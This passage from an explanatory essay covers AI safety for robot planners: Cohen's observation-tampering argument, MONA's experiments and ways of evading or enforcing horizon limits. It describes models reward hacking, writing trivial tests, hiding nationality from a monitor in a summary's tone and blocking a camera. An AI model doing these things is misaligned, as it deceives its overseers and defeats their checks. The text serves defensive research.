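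According to LawZero's short profile *Michael Cohen*, however, he found that under several assumptions, an advanced algorithm that plans over the long term with a learned model would probably interfere with its own observations. For example, a latent planner whose cost function depends only on the camera image could hold a print of the goal image in front of the lens. This would bring the latent distance close to zero without moving the cup. Fetching the print is a detour, so a flat planner with a short horizon would be unlikely to do it. Nobody has reported a planner fooling its camera this way.

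Cohen has also proposed deliberately limiting which consequences an agent is rewarded for. In "Boxed Myopic AI", a person talks to an agent inside a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent may be able to predict what happens outside, but it earns reward only for what happens before the door opens. Cohen conceded in the interview that this would be inconvenient for some uses, because the agent couldn't interact rapidly with the economy. The host added that businesses would by default build systems without this limit. Commercial pressure therefore works against the deliberate limit as it does against the accidental one, unless a law or a customer requires it.

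### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*Reward hacking* occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address the kind that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. Disabling the cart's switch has this structure. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards it expects later:

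$$r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j\ge1}\gamma^j r_j\Bigr].$$

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must give the approval without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn behaviour whose benefits come later, if the overseer can recognise its value in advance.

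Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests that made the second step easy. The model trained this way scored higher than the MONA model on the training reward but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

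In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor didn't detect it. When the researchers changed only the nationality, that model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model was unaffected and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

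The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is closest to a planner. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, which lose 0.5 points in total, so an agent that looks far enough ahead always scores higher by blocking the camera and pushing in the second box. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, though some horizon still gave good results without hacking.

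A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), reports figures for neural-network agents from the original study's released data. The ordinarily trained agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures don't come from a new training run, so they confirm the original result but don't independently replicate it.

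Heath's experiments replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Incompetence may therefore explain the absence of hacking, and it may also explain the flat planner's harmlessness.

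MONA doesn't prevent harm done in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, because it can reduce performance and the risks are still limited. MONA also becomes unreliable if the approval depends on outcomes. When they based approval in the loan task on a second, frozen model's decisions, the trained model learned to influence those decisions through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned.

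V-JEPA 2-AC isn't trained on rewards, so MONA doesn't apply to it directly. But the extra photographs that Assran and colleagues supplied have a similar effect, since a person decides that reaching the cup is worthwhile and the planner looks only a short way ahead. A learned step count is more like approval based on outcomes, because it favours whatever brought recorded agents to the goal sooner, even if nobody would have approved of the route.

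### A cap on imagined steps is easy to evade

Suppose a regulator limited planners to a horizon of at most five steps. The rule would ban the flat planner on the real arm, which looks six steps ahead and can't fetch a cup. It would allow the hierarchical planner, which looks two steps ahead at each level and usually succeeds. It would also allow a planner with a horizon of 1 whose cost function includes the number of steps remaining, although that planner could take the longest detours of the three.

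The regulator could also restrict the recordings used to train the cost. Li and colleagues' planner did much worse when its training pairs were at most 50 steps apart. But training a cost with the Bellman equation can combine short pieces of experience into a long route, as it did on the grid, where it compared only neighbouring cells. Even recordings of single steps could give the planner long foresight, if there were enough of them and the errors stayed small.

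*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes the same difficulty with limiting the computation an agent uses while running. An agent can reuse the stored result of an earlier calculation, take results from another agent, or learn from such results so that it no longer needs the calculation. A subgoal from a separate program is a stored result of this kind. Even training an agent to value only immediate reward may not be enough. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* cites work by Krueger and others which found that such training doesn't completely remove the incentive for far-sighted behaviour.

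The definition by Cohen and colleagues avoids part of the problem because it concerns which plans an algorithm prefers, regardless of how many steps the algorithm simulates. It could therefore cover a one-step planner with a long-range cost. It is harder to apply to a network that outputs actions without comparing plans.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, the agent may take $T$. A better cost function or a hidden source of subgoals wouldn't help the agent evade this limit, because it counts the actions the agent takes. However, Osogami assumes that developers can exclude harmful individual actions in advance. A robot arm can break a glass with a single 13 cm movement, and the cart can reach and disable its switch in only three steps.

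Another option is to measure foresight from behaviour. An inspector could show the cart scenes in which disabling a dummy switch benefits it after increasingly long delays, and record the longest delay at which the cart still tries to disable the switch. The result would reflect foresight from the search, the cost and the subgoals. It would hold only for the configuration tested, so the operator would have to lock the software afterwards or repeat the inspection after every change.

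### Safeguards that let the arm do its job

An operator can protect people and objects without relying on the planner to fail. Three kinds of protection cover different harms:

| Harm | Guardrail cost | Force and speed limits | Approval of subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm presses on a hand | Helps if the model predicts the contact | Reduce the injury | Rarely helps |
| Glass falls on the direct path | Helps if the cost covers glasses | Rarely help | Helps only if the subgoal shows it |
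| Arm disables a switch for a later gain | Helps if the cost covers the switch | Don't help | Helps if the image shows it |
| Arm stalls and drops its load | Helps if the model predicts the drop | Don't help | Rarely helps |

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper gave its proposed machine a built-in cost that training could not change. In later talks he called for *guardrail objectives*, which the machine must satisfy whatever its task. For a latent planner, a simple version adds a penalty $g$ for every predicted state that shows something forbidden:

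$$\lVert\hat z_T-z_g\rVert+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(\hat z_t).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. In the grid with the row of glasses, suppose the guardrail adds 3 points for touching a glass. Walking through the row then scores 5 and staying scores 3. The agent stays put at horizons up to 5 and walks around the row at horizons of 6 or more. The glasses are safe at every horizon, and a longer horizon now only makes the agent more useful.

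If a harm comes too late for the planner to predict, a guardrail has to penalise its cause. In the rolling-bottle example, a penalty for a fallen bottle doesn't help a planner that looks three steps ahead, because the bottle falls on the fourth step. A penalty of more than 3 points for touching the bottle would make the planner choose the careful route at every horizon in the example.

A guardrail also depends on the world model. The search favours plans with a low predicted cost, including those where the model wrongly predicts no contact. If the penalty's weight is too low, progress towards the goal can outweigh it. If the rule is absolute, the arm may freeze like the robots in crowds.

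A separate program that predicts further ahead could check the plans. *JANUS* (2026) trained a guard model to anticipate delayed risks from the first part of an agent's activity and to intervene before an unsafe action. On four safety benchmarks, the guard made attacks on the agents less successful while still letting them do their ordinary tasks. A robot arm could likewise use a long-range world model only to reject actions, though the guard would miss any danger that its model failed to predict.

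Force and speed limits don't depend on predictions. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, limits how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body. If the controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, an example limit of 50 newtons allows a target position at most 5 cm beyond the point of contact. Halving the arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. These limits apply equally to a flat planner, a hierarchical one or a network that outputs actions directly.

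But a force that is safe for a hand can still break things. A push of about 0.9 newtons, applied 12 cm above the table, can tip over a 300-gram glass with a base 7 cm wide if the glass doesn't slide first. An off switch may also need only a light press. Operators can add forbidden zones around such objects. Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind of safe envelope sensible but note that it works only where people understand the environment well enough to know which actions are dangerous.

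Having a person approve each subgoal deals with the switch more directly. The hierarchical planner's subgoals are lists of numbers, but its developers trained a decoder that turns them into pictures, which they used only to study the planner. An operator could check each picture before the arm moves and reject any subgoal that shows the switch disabled or a knife in the gripper. As in MONA, the person would judge the plan before seeing its outcome, and the arm could still take any detour that the person approved.

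But the picture may leave out what matters. Caselli and colleagues found that some decoded subgoals were diffuse and impossible to reach, and H-JEPA's upper levels drop details that change quickly. An image of the gripper holding the cup also doesn't show whether the arm will knock over a glass on the way.

Approval takes time as well. The real-arm planner chooses a new subgoal after every movement, so an attempt of 18 movements could require 18 approvals. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that checkpoints add monitoring work that may conflict with the need for speed. An operator could instead approve one subgoal for several movements, but the arm would then be unsupervised for longer. It would also have to keep pursuing that subgoal even if the planner could find a better one from a new camera image.
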